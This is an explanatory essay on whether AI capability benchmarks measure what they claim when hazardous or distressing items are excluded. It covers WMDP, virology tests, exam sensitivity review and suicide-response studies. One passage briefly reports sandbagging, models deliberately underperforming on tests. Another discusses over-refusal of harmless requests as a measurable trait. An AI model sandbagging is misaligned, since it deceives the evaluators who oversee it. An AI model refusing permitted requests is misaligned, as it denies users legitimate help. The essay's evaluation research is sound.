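# Construct validity of AI capability evaluations when sensitive content is excluded

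## What does it mean for a test to measure what it claims to measure?

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of an ability that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of intelligence and personality. People who test AI systems have since borrowed it because they too must use answers to a limited set of questions to judge whether a system can reason, write software or plan an experiment.

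It is harder to know what a test measures when testers leave questions out on purpose. Tests of what AI systems can do often omit hazardous, illegal or distressing material because writing, publishing or running it could cause harm. The remaining questions still produce a score, and people act on it. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, that benchmarks will be central to how the EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models with systemic risks. A regulator who relies on such a score needs to know what it measures.

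### Items, scores and constructs

An item is a single question or task on a test. A score summarises the responses to many items, usually as the percentage correct. A benchmark is a set of items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The construct is the ability that the test's makers want to learn about. Unlike the items and the score, it cannot be observed directly, so researchers have to infer it.

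Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". AI researchers replace "people" with "models". This substitution can mislead, because we learned from long experience with humans to expect that someone who answers questions about a skill also has the skill.

The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Two ways to validate a test were already familiar. One compares the test with a criterion, which is some outcome the tester cares about. For example, an employer may not care whether applicants can handle blocks, but a block test may predict who will do the job well. The other defines a universe of possible items and samples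 from it. The committee introduced construct validity for cases where no criterion or universe of items fully captures the quality being tested.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrated construct validation with an imagined test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating. It doesn't establish that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. Suppose the investigator then finds that the test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results make anxiety a more plausible interpretation than ambition. Cronbach and Meehl held that no result could ever settle the question, and that researchers adopt a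 construct for as long as its predictions hold up.

They also showed how to put rough numbers on the problem. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in its scores (.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If the same test correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36% of that variation reflects creativity. The true share lies between 36% and 84%, and two correlations can't narrow that range much.

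Psychologists went on to treat content, criterion and construct validity as three separate types, any of which might substitute for the others. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) rejected that division and restated a unified account he had published in 1989. He held that validity is one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the ways people interpret scores and act on them. It is a property of the score's meaning rather than of the test, so a benchmark can be judged valid only for a particular conclusion. The same result might support the claim that a model knows textbook biology but give no support to the claim that it could not help a novice in a laboratory.

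Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as validity evidence. Some measurement specialists thought this overburdened the concept, but he replied that values were already part of what scores mean. The dispute has little practical importance when a benchmark is only used to rank models, but it matters more when scores influence whether a company releases one.

### Two ways for a score to mislead

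Messick named two main threats to construct validity and thought both were present in every test. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out an important part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores differ because of something other than the construct.

The following invented test has both faults. A biologist wants to measure practical laboratory biology, which she takes to consist of five topics: cell structure, genetics, microscopy, growing cultures, and working out why an experiment failed. She writes ten four-option questions on each of the first four topics but, short of time, none on the fifth. In the genetics questions, she also fell into the habit of making the correct option the longest.

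Three models take the test. Model A scores eight out of ten on every topic the test covers, and model B scores seven. Model C scores six out of ten on three topics. It has no knowledge of genetics but gets all ten genetics questions right by always picking the longest option. On the topic the test leaves out, A would have scored one out of ten, B eight and C six.

| | Test as written (40 questions) | Genetics reworded (40 questions) | Fifth topic added too (50 questions) |
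|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| Model C | 70% | 51% | 53% |

Rewording the genetics questions leaves model C guessing, with an expected 2.5 out of ten correct, and lowers its score by 19 points. Adding the fifth topic puts model B ahead of model A. Model A's original 80% was accurate, since it answered 32 of the 40 questions correctly. The mistake was inferring ability in "practical laboratory biology" from those 40 questions.

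One of the two faults is easier to detect. B and C have the same total, but anyone who looks at the separate questions will see that C has a perfect record in genetics and a middling one elsewhere, and may suspect a problem. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls on researchers to publish such *item-level* results, arguing that many validity problems cannot be diagnosed from totals. The missing topic is harder to detect because no pattern in the 40 answers reveals it. To notice it, one has to compare the test with a description of the ability.

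Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Model C benefited from what Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness, where clues in the wording or format let some test-takers answer correctly without the ability being tested. Construct-irrelevant difficulty occurs, for example, when a science test demands so much reading that poor readers fail it however much science they know. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and people argue about it. In Messick's example, skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a goal.

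Three American professional bodies have jointly published standards for educational and psychological testing since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* (NCME, the National Council on Measurement in Education, is one of the three). The 1999 edition largely followed Messick and divided validity evidence into five kinds:

- Content evidence comes from comparing the items with a definition of the ability, which is how the biologist would discover her missing topic.
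- Response-process evidence concerns how test-takers reach their answers; if students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, as Cronbach and Meehl noted, a low score no longer means poor mathematics.
- Evidence from internal structure is the pattern among the items themselves, such as a block of genetics questions that ranks models quite differently from the other thirty.
- Evidence from relations to other measures shows whether scores rise and fall with other tests of the same ability (convergent evidence) and stay apart from tests of different ones (discriminant evidence).
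- Evidence from consequences concerns what happens when people act on the scores, and whether any resulting harm traces back to a fault in the test.

### Capability, willingness, elicitation and uplift

Developers train many AI models to decline certain requests, so a model may know an answer and withhold it. Examiners of schoolchildren seldom face this problem on the same scale. A test score can therefore depend on a model's willingness to answer when asked as well as its capability. When the model itself refuses, a simple scoring rule gives it zero, as it would for a wrong answer. If the construct is capability, that zero is a case of irrelevant difficulty. If the construct is what an ordinary customer could get out of the finished product, the refusal is part of what the tester wants to measure. Both are reasonable things to measure, but a single score can't measure both.

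Some evidence suggests that a model's caution is a trait separate from its ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The ranking from OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal (the tendency to decline harmless requests), correlated far more strongly with those from other over-refusal benchmarks than with those from benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The study also found that models which refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. If caution is a separate trait, a tester who wants to measure ability has to keep it out of the score.

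Even a fully willing model may perform below its ability if elicitation is poor. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance, such as worked examples, a search engine or extra training on similar tasks. To check their data, Desai and colleagues compared their rankings of three models on 14 benchmarks with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks. It was 0.25 on the other four, where a model writes its answer freely and scores only if the answer matches a label exactly. Desai and colleagues attribute the disagreement to answer formatting, since HELM had first shown the models a few worked examples and they had not. A rank correlation across only three models is weak evidence, but it is plausible that a model loses fewer points to formatting when it has seen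 the expected format.

Failure under weak elicitation is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. Success is better evidence that it has the ability, provided the items don't give away their answers as the genetics questions did. Deliberate underperformance, called "sandbagging", makes failures even harder to interpret. Eriksson and colleagues cite work showing that people can program models to do badly on tests.

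Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the model than with the resources they already had. Suppose novices with textbooks and the internet complete three laboratory exercises out of ten, and novices who also have the model complete four. The uplift is one exercise in ten, whatever the model scores on a benchmark. A model with a high score may add little if people can quickly find the same information by searching. Uplift may be large even with a mediocre score if the model supplies the step on which people get stuck. Measuring uplift requires human participants and a comparison group, so it costs far more than running a benchmark. But it is closer to what a government wants to know about a hazardous capability, meaning an ability that would materially help someone cause serious harm.

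### How AI researchers handle validity

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how far the makers of AI benchmarks attend to construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model cut them to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one, and answered the same questions about each. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so small differences between the review's percentages deserve little weight.

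Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers applied a lenient standard, in some cases counting papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones.

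Bean and colleagues give an example of underrepresentation in which nobody removed any content. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, where language models have had trouble. The remedies Bean and colleagues propose include a checklist for benchmark authors, and one of its first entries is to state the scope of the measured phenomenon and acknowledge any excluded aspects.

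Desai and colleagues studied validity through benchmark scores rather than what papers say about it. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they asked what best predicts whether two benchmarks will rank models similarly. A shared concept predicted similar rankings (a regression coefficient of 0.138), but a shared answer-and-scoring format was twice as predictive (0.275). When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the contribution of shared concept vanished. Their concept labels are broad, and they acknowledge that a concept like safety may have many aspects that need not correlate. Even so, the result is a reason to worry about choosing benchmarks by name.

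Bean and colleagues covered peer-reviewed conference papers, so they missed tests that AI companies build and release without peer review. Desai and colleagues left out any benchmark whose data were not public. Most of what researchers know about the validity of AI tests therefore concerns tests that anyone can download, and the most sensitive questions are the least likely to be in them.

The biologist could repair her test in an afternoon by writing ten questions about failed experiments, because she had left them out by accident and the topic was harmless. Tests of hazardous knowledge, such as the public benchmark WMDP, leave material out because of what it contains, and that reason still holds after the test is finished. The resulting gap is in the part of the construct closest to the harm that readers of the score want to know about.

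## What is removed from AI test sets, and why?

People who write tests of hazardous knowledge leave material out for different reasons and at different stages, and both affect what anyone can later learn about the gap. A topic that a lawyer removed may be no more dangerous than one that stayed in. A model can still be tested privately on questions that were written and then removed, but not on questions that were never written.

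### Reasons for leaving material out

Some items are removed because they could help an attacker. A scored question needs a correct answer, so a large set of questions about making a weapon would double as partial instructions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore avoided testing the most dangerous knowledge directly in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Their benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), is a public set of 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They filtered it heavily but acknowledged that it might still "inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use".

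Export control is a separate reason for removing material. American law restricts the spread of some technical information as well as the sale of goods. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military items, and the Export Administration Regulations mainly cover items with both civilian and military uses. Whether these rules cover a piece of information is a different question from whether it would help an attacker. Other laws forbid people to possess certain material at all, and the clearest case is child sexual abuse imagery.

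Testers may also want to protect the people who write or grade the items. Reading descriptions of abuse or suicide for weeks can harm a grader even if the material would be useless to a criminal. This concern hardly applies to multiple-choice questions about growing viruses.

Finally, some experiments would be unethical to run. The most direct way to find out whether a model helps people make a dangerous pathogen would be to let them try, so testers substitute something harmless. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools for multi-step tasks. To find out whether a model's work would succeed in a real laboratory, the team had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the code for a robot that joins pieces of DNA. The robot used the control DNA from a commercial kit, and all three attempts succeeded. An attacker would need the same technique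 to assemble a hazardous sequence, and the kit let the team test it without making one. It is plausible, but still an inference, that the result would carry over to hazardous DNA.

### The stage at which material drops out

Some topics are missing because nobody wrote about them, as with failed experiments in the biologist's test. Outsiders may not notice such a gap unless the test's makers mention it.

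When test writers remove questions they have already written, they still have those questions as a withheld set. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions from WMDP, about one for every ten they kept, and could later compare a model's scores on the removed and kept questions.

Other developers keep test items private but still use them. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of biology agents, has 107 tasks but publishes only two paired examples. The rest are "held under restricted access", which the paper describes as accepted practice in biosecurity research. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much models help beginners, required participants to agree not to share the questions they saw. Private items count towards the score, so in principle it still covers their content, but most readers cannot check what that content is.

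Test material isn't always kept private because it is dangerous, though. Some test makers hold questions back only to catch models that have memorised the public ones. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, and report that companies also withhold details that seem unrelated to hazard. One of their examples is a trial that Anthropic ran for its model Claude Opus 4, in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. Anthropic didn't say whether scores could exceed 100%. Readers need to know the range of the scale to interpret the result, and disclosing it wouldn't help an attacker.

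Li and colleagues published WMDP partly in reaction to this secrecy. They argued that private tests cover a few specific routes to harm and prevent outside researchers from working on the problem. Because WMDP would be public, they had to leave out the most dangerous material.

### How Li and colleagues chose the topics

Academics and technical consultants began with threat models, step-by-step accounts of how an attacker might proceed, and then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know at each step. The work cost over $200,000.

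In a biological attack, the attacker starts with an idea, goes through cycles of designing, building, testing and learning, and then releases the agent. WMDP's 1,273 biology questions concentrate on agents that could cause a pandemic. For the idea stage, they cover the history of biological weapons, published research on making pathogens more transmissible or virulent, and the engineering of viruses to carry genes. For building, they cover methods of reconstructing viruses and ways people might get access to pathogens. Questions on laboratory measurements represent testing and learning.

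Coverage is thinner for design and release. Li and colleagues describe design as retrieving the blueprint of an agent, such as its DNA sequence, but they list no question topics for it. For release, they relied on the historical questions and deliberately added nothing more about pandemic pathogens. They also say that some areas of dual-use biology (work that can serve both good and harmful ends) can't be listed publicly, so readers can't list all the missing topics or judge how much they matter.

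The 1,987 cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it, using the tool, and keeping control of the machine. Of these, 1,242 concern finding weaknesses and building tools, and only 20 concern gathering information. Li and colleagues chose this emphasis because finding and exploiting a weakness is often the hardest part of an attack. The 408 chemistry questions cover the steps from buying a weapon's materials to using the weapon, with 78 on synthesis but only 19 on purification and 15 on avoiding detection. A single percentage for chemistry would mostly reflect the larger categories.

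WMDP leaves out some harmless material as well as dangerous material. Li and colleagues also built the benchmark for research on unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. They wrote questions mainly about offensive knowledge, because a model that unlearned biosafety procedures would be less useful to legitimate laboratories. WMDP is therefore of little use for testing whether a model understands laboratory safety.

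### Green, yellow and red

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three colours. Green is general knowledge that a model ought to keep, such as the fact that mitochondria supply a cell with energy or that ransomware is malicious software. Red is knowledge that would directly help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Yellow lies between them and includes expert virology and the prerequisite skills for researching software vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues built WMDP from questions about yellow knowledge, hoping that the answers would indicate how much red knowledge a model has.

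There were three kinds of proxy item. A precursor is knowledge that the hazardous knowledge builds on. A neighbour is knowledge from the same subject that is close to the hazardous knowledge but not part of it. A component is one part of the hazardous knowledge.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could brew beer but isn't allowed to ask about beer. A precursor question might be about malting barley, which a brewer needs done before starting. A neighbour question might be about making cider, and a component question might be about the temperature at which yeast works best. A model could answer all three and still brew bad beer. It might have no information about hops, or it might be able to describe each step but not put them together in order.

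The questions that Li and colleagues published cover knowledge closely related to hazardous information. In biology, they asked about research on making existing pathogens more dangerous, which is a precursor to developing new ones. In chemistry, some questions within a topic such as synthesis are much more hazardous than others, so they collected questions close to the hazardous ones. In cybersecurity, a harmful program has several components, including the part that spreads it and the part that does the damage, and they asked about those that are mainly useful for attacks. They concede that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into the steps for making a weapon.

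### Expert and legal review

Li and colleagues then asked experts in each field to flag questions they considered sensitive, and dropped those questions immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts checked every question in those subjects for sensitive information. Cybersecurity questions did not get this second check. Separately, at least two experts from different organisations reviewed every question in the benchmark for quality. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team assess whether publication would comply with the two sets of export rules.

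The experts who flagged questions worked from "their own risk models", so the line between yellow and red depended partly on who was reviewing. A single flag was enough to remove a question. This is sensible when publication can't be undone, but it means the retained set depends on how cautious the most worried reviewer was, as well as on how hazardous the material was.

The benchmark also shrank after its release. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, listed 4,157 questions, 489 more than the paper's 3,668. Scores from the first release and the later version therefore come from different tests with the same name.

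The paper also lists limits unrelated to filtering. Multiple-choice questions may miss dangers that appear only when a model carries out a whole task. Many of the biology questions came from freely available papers, so a model may have memorised the answers in training. Some critics object that a lack of equipment and materials, rather than of knowledge, holds attackers back. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease those constraints, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them.

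### How people use and rate WMDP now

In the original 2024 WMDP paper, the strongest model, GPT-4, already scored 82.2% on the biology questions. A year later, Ho and Berg judged the benchmark largely saturated, meaning that models' scores were too high to distinguish them. They thought many of its questions resembled a science quiz more than real laboratory work, possibly because the benchmark was designed for unlearning.

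Researchers still use WMDP, sometimes in altered form. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, describes the benchmark's biology questions as a test of "biothreat-related yet harmless knowledge". That description fits a set of yellow questions better than the original paper's phrase, "hazardous knowledge". The study also made a stricter version by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. This left 868 of the 1,273 biology questions, so about a third had allowed the kind of guessing that Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness.

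WMDP appeared again in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026), a safety assessment of a coding model that anyone can download. The four models that Meta compared scored between 61.4% and 70.5% on the cybersecurity questions. These were not the strongest models of the time, but the range suggests that higher scores were still possible on this part of the benchmark. The highest scorer, Llama 4 Maverick, solved the fewest challenges on Cybench, a set of 40 practical hacking challenges, with seven, while the lowest scorer, gpt-oss-120b, solved the most, with 11. A difference of four challenges in a comparison of four models is weak evidence, but the reversal is a reason not to treat a knowledge score as a measure of hacking skill.

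### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, built a narrower test called the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover the practical knowledge needed in a virus laboratory, with a focus on working out why an experiment failed. In its April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio describes the test as "excluding both general molecular biology methods and overtly hazardous material".

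The test excludes general methods so that a model can't earn points for knowledge that any molecular biologist has, which should make the score reflect virology more closely. It also excludes hazardous material, for safety rather than better measurement, and this narrows what the test covers. Ho and Berg considered the test substantially more informative about real biological risk than WMDP because it draws on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. They report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%.

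SecureBio has since written companion tests for some of the excluded material. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers general methods, and GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on it. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work on viruses that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse, and GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it. Both tests use only text, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the 52.0%, but they don't support the idea that more hazardous questions must be harder.

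Test users can remove more questions themselves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) bases its Virology Capabilities Test score on the 107 text-only questions. It excludes the other 172 because of their format, as they need images. The report counts 279 questions in the full test, while SecureBio counts 322.

Meta's report shows how a developer can combine tests from several levels of hazard. It sorts its biology and chemistry tests as follows:

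| | Public | Private, dual-use | Private, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | WMDP; part of LAB-Bench | Virology and Molecular Biology Capabilities Tests | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test; Meta BioKnowledge Proxy |
| Experimental design | BioLP-Bench; parts of LAB-Bench | None | Meta BioProtocol Proxy |

The middle cell of the bottom row is empty, so Meta had no private dual-use test of experimental design. Even the high-risk column involves some substitution, because Meta defines it as covering workflows that lead directly to harmful agents "or to intentional proxies of those agents". Meta lists construct validity as a limitation of both its cybersecurity and biology results.

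### Rules in general benchmarks and agent tests

Benchmarks of general ability can exclude hazardous subjects before anyone writes a question. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they prohibited "content related to weapons of mass destruction". The Center for AI Safety's call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, set a broader restriction under the heading "Weaponization Restrictions": "Do not submit questions related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyberweapons, or virology."

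The restriction on virology covers an entire science, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Anyone who read only the paper would assume that ordinary virology questions were allowed. The paper's list of the fifty most common subjects includes microbiology and immunology but not virology, as one would expect if contributors followed the stricter rule. A high score on the biology questions is therefore poor evidence about a model's knowledge of virology. The novice uplift study mentioned earlier included Humanity's Last Exam among its benchmarks, but it also used the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers some of the missing material.

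Tests of biology agents can't exclude dangerous subjects without defeating their purpose. Liu and colleagues propose that such tests should measure abilities that could help someone cause serious biological harm "while minimizing information hazards". Their benchmark, ABC-Bench, has three tasks: designing DNA fragments that would get past the checks suppliers run on orders, designing fragments that can be joined together, and programming a laboratory robot. A rule like that of Humanity's Last Exam would presumably have excluded the first task. All three are steps on a possible route to obtaining a hazardous sequence, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the route has other steps that the benchmark doesn't test.

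## When does removing distressing material improve a test?

Publishers of school examinations were removing upsetting material long before AI evaluations existed, partly to measure ability more accurately. Suppose a girl whose father has just died takes a reading test, and the passage describes a funeral. She may do badly even if she reads well. In Messick's terms, her grief is a source of construct-irrelevant difficulty. A passage about beekeeping would test the same skill and probably give a more accurate score.

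The swap works because people can show how well they read on almost any subject. An examination for funeral directors couldn't make it.

### The rule and its exception

ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE admissions test, calls a test fair if its scores are equally valid for different groups of test-takers (*Guidelines for Developing Fair Tests and Communications*, 2022). Upsetting material can make a test unfair when it distracts some groups more than others, especially since test-takers are often anxious and short of time. ETS therefore asks its writers to avoid several dozen topics, including murder, suicide, torture, war and pandemics.

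Writers may still use any of these topics if the topic is important for validity and no similarly important substitute exists. In ETS's example, detailed descriptions of the symptoms of certain illnesses don't belong in a school reading test but may be necessary in a test for doctors. A nursing examination may have to ask about death for the same reason. ETS also expects people to cope better with material they meet regularly in their work, so such a question is less likely to unsettle nurses.

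The joint professional standards for testing contain a similar exception. DRC, a company that develops school tests, quotes Standard 7.4 of the 1999 edition, under which developers should try to eliminate content that members of racial, ethnic, gender or other groups generally regard as offensive, "except when judged to be necessary for adequate representation of the domain". Standard 3.2 of the 2014 edition, which appears in Smarter Balanced's *Bias and Sensitivity Guidelines* (2021), requires developers to measure the intended construct and to minimise the influence of characteristics irrelevant to it. Removing a passage can reduce that influence but make the test a worse measure of the construct.

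ETS leaves a good deal to judgement. It accepts a mathematics question about a car's average speed, even though some students will have been in crashes. It rejects one about the average number of children killed in car accidents each year, unless the question is necessary for the test. ETS also warns that overzealous reviewers can damage validity, and that a test can be unfair because of what it leaves out. For example, a test with only multiple-choice questions disadvantages any group that writes well if writing matters in the subject.

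### Do upsetting questions change scores?

The measurement argument for sensitivity review depends on distress lowering scores, but there is little evidence that it does. Grand, Golubovich and colleagues (2013), in *The detection and influence of problematic item content in ability tests*, tested whether insensitive questions show *differential item functioning* between men and women. This occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. They expected to find it and didn't, and the insensitive questions didn't provoke negative reactions from test-takers either. But an insensitive question isn't necessarily a distressing one, and a comparison by sex can't show how a question about a funeral affects the recently bereaved.

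Laboratory studies of emotion give mixed results. The Psychonomic Society's *Watch this … but stay calm* describes experiments in which people were slower and less accurate on an attention task when unpleasant pictures appeared in the background. But *Effect of negative emotional content on working memory and long-term memory* (Kensinger and Corkin, 2003) found no difference in accuracy between negative and neutral material on working-memory tasks. *The Effect of Emotional Content on Text Recall* (Barnett, Haberyan and Weisbach, 2017) added positive or negative emotional events to a factual text. The groups recalled the same amount, although those who read the positive version did better on a short-answer quiz. This study was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight.

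The results may differ because of where the emotion comes from. The unpleasant pictures were unrelated to the attention task and competed with it. On a reading test, the upsetting passage is what the student is trying to concentrate on, which is closer to the other two studies. Even so, an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If two students in every hundred lose ten points because of a passage, the average falls by only 0.2 points, a drop most studies would miss.

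Examiners can also have good reason to remove a passage that has no effect on scores. Eduqas, a British exam board, works with a charity for bereaved military children so that its questions don't re-traumatise grieving students. After the bombing at a Manchester concert in 2017, British exam boards checked more than 2,000 papers for upsetting content, according to Tes' *More than 2,000 exam papers checked for sensitive questions* (2017). They changed at least two, one of which referred directly to terrorism. That seems to me the right kind of response, because the boards made few changes after a wide search, and did so for the sake of students who might have known the victims.

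### Can reviewers recognise a bad question?

Any review requires someone to decide which questions to remove. In *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees*, researchers gave reviewers questions whose flaws the researchers had already classified. The reviewers' accuracy ranged from 83% to 94%, and they were better at spotting cultural flaws than technical ones.

Reviewers do less well on questions without a known answer. In *An Examination of Common Sensitivity Review Practices in Test Development*, Golubovich, Grand and colleagues (2014) found that experts agreed only modestly about how sensitive a question was. The experts mostly encountered subtle problems, and not all of the experts had received training or adequate guidance. In the 2013 study, where the reviewers were students, Grand and colleagues found small but statistically significant differences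 in accuracy depending on who was reviewing.

Even an accurate reviewer will remove many suitable questions if unsuitable ones are rare. Suppose 20 questions out of 1,000 are unsuitable, and a reviewer judges each kind correctly 90% of the time. She will remove 18 of the 20 unsuitable questions and 98 of the 980 suitable ones, so about five-sixths of the questions she removes are suitable. If a second, equally accurate reviewer works independently and either can veto a question, they will remove nearly all the unsuitable questions but also about 186 suitable ones.

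A publisher of reading tests can tolerate removing some passages unnecessarily, since there are plenty of others. This is a bigger problem for tests of hazardous knowledge. Some of the questions removed from WMDP because a single expert flagged them may have been both harmless and hard to replace.

### The New York Regents examinations

New York State's Regents English exams show how badly sensitivity review can go wrong. In 2002, Jeanne Heifetz, a parent in Brooklyn, compared passages in ten of the exams with the books they came from and found that the examiners had altered most of the passages. They had cut references to race, religion, ethnicity, sex, nudity and alcohol, along with mild profanity. N. R. Kleinfield reported her findings in *The Elderly Man and the Sea?*, published in The New York Times that June.

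The examiners removed mentions of Judaism from an excerpt by the Yiddish writer Isaac Bashevis Singer, so that "Most Jewish women" became "Most women". Annie Dillard's memoir *An American Childhood* describes her visits to a library in a Black neighbourhood where she was almost the only white visitor. They also removed that passage's references to race, which were its point.

The state's sensitivity guidelines, which appear in Education Week's *Former New York State ‘Sensitivity Review’ Guidelines* (2002), help to explain how this happened. On gender, reviewers had to ask whether the material favoured one group, presented a stereotype, was offensive to males or females, or was hard for either to understand. None of these four questions concerned whether the test needed the material, so they could give reviewers a reason to cut a passage but not to keep it. In early June, Education Commissioner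 Richard Mills ordered the state to replace the guidelines with less restrictive ones.

These edits damaged the test in two ways. If the construct is the ability to interpret literature, a test without race or religion leaves out much of what literature is about. The altered passages could also mislead a good reader, who might look for the point of Dillard's visits and not find it. ETS is more careful. It applies its guidelines less strictly to published texts than to passages its own staff write, and accepts unrevised historical or literary material when authenticity is an important part of the construct.

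A long list of banned topics can cause similar trouble. New York City's education department asked test writers to avoid some 50 topics, including birthdays and dinosaurs, according to The Week's *PC madness*. The schools chancellor, Dennis Walcott, defended the list as suited to a diverse student body. Excluding dinosaurs is more understandable given that some American states restrict them in skills tests because of their association with evolution, as ETS notes. But a biology test may need to include them, even though a reading test does not.

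### What carries over to AI tests

The argument about distress in students doesn't apply directly to language models, because we have no reason to assume that a passage about a funeral distracts a model as it might a grieving child. Upsetting wording can still change a model's answers, for example by triggering a refusal, but this effect comes from how developers trained the model and needs a different remedy.

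The exception for necessary material also works well for AI tests. Developers who want to know whether a model can summarise news reports can leave out reports of torture and lose little, but a test of how it responds to someone who is suicidal has to include suicide. The New York guidelines also show why an AI test needs a rule about what to keep, because a reviewer who is asked only whether an item is disturbing will remove the items that a safety test most needs.

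Distress also matters because people often have to read and grade what the model writes. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024), in *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, surveyed people who review harmful material for online platforms. Those who saw distressing content more frequently also reported more psychological distress. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't prove that the content caused the distress, though that seems likely.

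It is less clear how much graders' distress makes their grades less accurate. A tired or upset grader might skim the worst responses, and one who has read hundreds of them might become numb and mark serious failures as minor. Graders who find the work hardest may also leave, and then the labels reflect the judgement of those who stay. A test developer can check whether graders' standards have changed by mixing in responses that the same people graded earlier and comparing the two sets of labels.

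Developers can also reduce graders' exposure without removing items. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) had online workers moderate disturbing images through six interfaces, some of which blurred the image and let workers reveal parts of it when necessary. Interactive blurring reduced the emotional impact without making workers slower or less accurate. Blurring won't work as well for a long conversation about suicide, because the grader has to read the words to judge them. Rotating graders and limiting their hours seem more promising there. Either is better than dropping the hardest items to spare the graders, because then nobody learns how the model handles them.

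### Suicide and self-harm

Unlike tests of biological knowledge, tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal users measure how the model behaves when someone may be in danger, so declining to answer can be a correct response, a poor one, or part of a good one. The material is distressing to write and grade, and a question about methods of suicide could be harmful to publish. Test writers therefore have an incentive to choose mild scenarios. For example, a person might say they feel hopeless and ask where to find help, and most models will presumably recommend a helpline.

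McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of questions in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. They wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinical experts rated the risk of answering each one on a five-level scale from very low to very high. The researchers put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for 9,000 responses in total. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly and never answered the very-high-risk ones directly. But the three chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish among the intermediate levels.

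If the researchers had used only the questions at the two ends of the scale, ChatGPT and Claude would have looked perfectly calibrated. The models were poorly calibrated on questions that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous. The hard cases therefore aren't always the most graphic ones, and a reviewer who removes only the most disturbing questions may keep them, but will lose them by removing everything above a low level of risk.

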